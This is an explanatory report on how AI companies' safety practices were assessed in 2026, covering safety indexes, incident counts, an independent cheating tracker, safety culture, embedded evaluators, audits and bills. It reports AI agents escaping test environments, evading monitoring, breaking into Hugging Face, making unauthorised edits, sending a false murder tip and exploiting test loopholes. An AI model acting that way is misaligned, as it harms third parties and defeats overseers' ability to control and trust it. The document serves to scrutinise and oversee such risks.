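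The choice of benchmark also affects the results. The benchmark comes from the risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also worked on the scoring. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one percentage point, and OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29% if governance didn't count. Anthropic's score is also for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check any score against the text.

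Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can continue development with little risk of violating its framework.

### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies using 37 indicators. Besides policies, these include test results, outside testing, whistleblower protection and the handling of past incidents. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

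| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute also graded companies on current harms, governance and information sharing, which the table omits.

 

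The grades cover conduct better than SaferAI's scores do, but they still depend heavily on the companies' own accounts. The institute can't verify most of what the companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and change, didn't answer and came last. It told AFP that the Index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

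Some indicators have little to do with errors, such as those on military sales and the watermarking of AI-made images. Others give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey or for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's work, because its area on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence. If those criteria leave something out, both assessments will probably miss it.

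The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's joint top grade for risk assessment doesn't reflect the missed warnings before the attack. This doesn't make the grade wrong, since OpenAI did run a broad set of tests and invite outsiders to run more, but thorough testing doesn't ensure that a company will act on a warning.

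The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of an industry-wide pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

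### Tens of thousands of incidents

In autumn 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Asianet Newsable, which relayed the report, the incidents included models getting around restrictions, escaping from isolated test environments, setting up message boards, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitoring. Some happened in real use and others during red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

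The total combines events of very different seriousness. An attempt to leave a test environment that fails immediately may count the same as a break-in at another company. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. About 1,200 agents used the message board before the Hugging Face attack, and an investigator could record that as one incident, 1,200 incidents or more than 70,000 messages. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he alleged a far smaller number, 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

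As with OpenAI's six published reports, the count means little without the number of runs examined. Asianet Newsable explains that companies can carry out hundreds of thousands of runs, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces tens of thousands of incidents. On those figures the percentage would not be very small, because even 10,000 incidents in 900,000 runs is more than 1%. But the article doesn't show that the incidents came from those runs, and some came from real use, where there are far more requests.

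Even a proper rate can mislead readers who don't know the test conditions. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but these were adversarial tests in which the model could not finish the task without escaping. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. The figure is still useful because impossible tasks helped cause the Hugging Face breach. If a company accidentally gave such a model 1,000 impossible tasks, it should expect about 15 escape attempts.

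Rates measured by independent testers can be compared more fairly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

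Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Every model faces the same scenarios, so failure rates can be calculated and compared. But 25 scenarios cover a small part of what agents do, and a developer could train its models to do well on such tests. The results also show that a company's overall grade is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. Google DeepMind came third in the AI Safety Index, well ahead of xAI, but its Flash model cheated more often than xAI's model.

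### The dispute over safety culture

An organisation's safety culture is the habits and priorities that determine how its staff respond to a danger when no rule covers it, or when following the rule would delay a launch. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, made safety culture the centre of his criticism when he resigned from the company in October 2026. In his essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he writes that in three and a half years there he never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

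He called for AI companies to draw on the expertise of older industries, and to hold off building much more capable systems until new research can ensure that such systems make safe choices when nobody is watching. He thinks ensuring this is a scientific problem that more money and effort would not solve without new ideas.

Robinson saw only one company from the inside, and hiring engineers from aviation would not by itself have stopped the agents in July. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had no obvious reason to agree with him, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Achiam added that the practices of a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents, which implies that they once were. Mowshowitz disagrees that they were, and argues that a company has to prepare for its next models before it has them.

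Another disagreement concerns iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regrets helping to spread the idea because he thinks it gave companies an excuse for sloppiness. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that the policy had been a massive success, and that if further progress now looks too dangerous, the industry will have learned this from deployment. Brundage accepts that some things can be learned only in use, but he objects to releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about, since it learns nothing new about them from the release. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users falls between known and unknown flaws, because expert testers had felt that something was wrong but had not identified it.

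Bonta's lawsuit makes the harsher charge, not yet tested in court, that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. In OpenAI's defence, Sam Altman said that the company had reported incidents more slowly than it would have liked because it had to understand an enormous volume of agents' records and work with the organisations affected. The company can also point to its pauses in training and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which both delayed products it wanted to sell.

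Critics reply that OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it appears to have. AI Central, a newsletter, notes that all of OpenAI's commercial products kept running during the autumn pause, while the company moved 5–10% of its computing power to safety monitoring. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the company would not "take ourselves far off the frontier". Leaving the products on was reasonable, since the immediate trouble came from models in training. But Chen's remark suggests that OpenAI will pause only for as long as it can stay close to its rivals.

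Anthropic has a better reputation, but the evidence for it is thin. Mowshowitz finds that its technical staff take the dangers more seriously than staff elsewhere, but he has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their competitors. These impressions come from private conversations that nobody else can check. Anthropic has publicly asked for rules that would bind everyone. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed his September essay with a second one, which listed five things that legislation should include and the steps Anthropic had already taken alone.

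AI Central takes a different view, that the press and politicians have exaggerated the individual incidents. It describes several from the same few weeks:

- A 16-year-old with no experience of climbing outdoors asked Claude for a way down Crown Mountain, near Vancouver. Claude described a route that did not exist, and rescuers had to fetch him from the foot of a cliff.
- An Anthropic model under test sent a made-up tip about a murder to a website on unsolved cases in Philadelphia. It went into the site's spam folder.
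- OpenAI agents made unauthorised edits on sites run by Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, and sent millions of automated requests. Wikimedia believes that the requests may have contributed to a partial outage, but no public content changed.

The newsletter compares the coverage to that of plane crashes, which are rare and dramatic, while safe landings go unreported. It is right that the public seldom hears how often AI systems work properly, and that a list of bad cases can't show how often they fail. It is less convincing when it treats errors as harmless because they ended without harm. In two of these cases, a rescue team and a spam filter limited the damage, and neither belonged to the developer. The newsletter also mentions the attack on Hugging Face and an agent's access to private files on an Australian government site, but it doesn't address either one when it argues that the incidents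 "deflated" on inspection.

The delays in notifying people support the companies' critics. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, but the company didn't discover it until 28 September and told the Philadelphia police nine days later. Even a company with good intentions can be slow to notify people if it doesn't know what its agents are doing.

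### What embedded evaluators can see

Critics and companies agree that outsiders should check more of this work. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company for weeks or months and sees unpublished material. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and they worked on its computers, which stayed in the building.

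In three weeks, the researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has since repaired those that affected its live safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a short summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The researchers had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find faults a company has missed, but the public can learn much less from it about how serious those faults were.

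On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will look for models that secretly work against their developers.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
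- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

This access is much more limited than an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, whose group Nightingale exposed the agents' posts on the German wiki, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so someone who knew about an ignored warning might keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

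Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer pilot. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

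All four tasks concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That is a sensible place to start after the events of the summer, but it leaves out most errors that happen when customers use the models. For example, an evaluator who studies whether a model deceives its developer won't learn whether a hospital's pharmacists read the requests the model sends them.

### What an auditor can enforce

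OpenAI chose its evaluators and can decline to renew its agreements with them. It links these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, the companies agreed to outside assessments of their safety controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but as AI Central points out, it has no enforcement mechanism.

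*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House body in charge of the accord has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that depends on the fee has a reason to avoid offending its client. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but the law sets standards for their work and penalties for doing it badly. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, it avoided part of the problem by taking no payment, although it accepted computing credits.

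Three proposals in Congress would give outside checks legal force. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft in early December, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, so the testers would not depend on the developer for their income. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

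An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028, and a company can't withdraw from a legal duty as it can from a voluntary agreement. How much the audits achieve will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Annual audits are also better suited to checking procedures than individual models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, cancelled its successor the same month and had GPT-6.2 Astra in use by early December, so an annual audit would have come too late to examine most of these models before their release.
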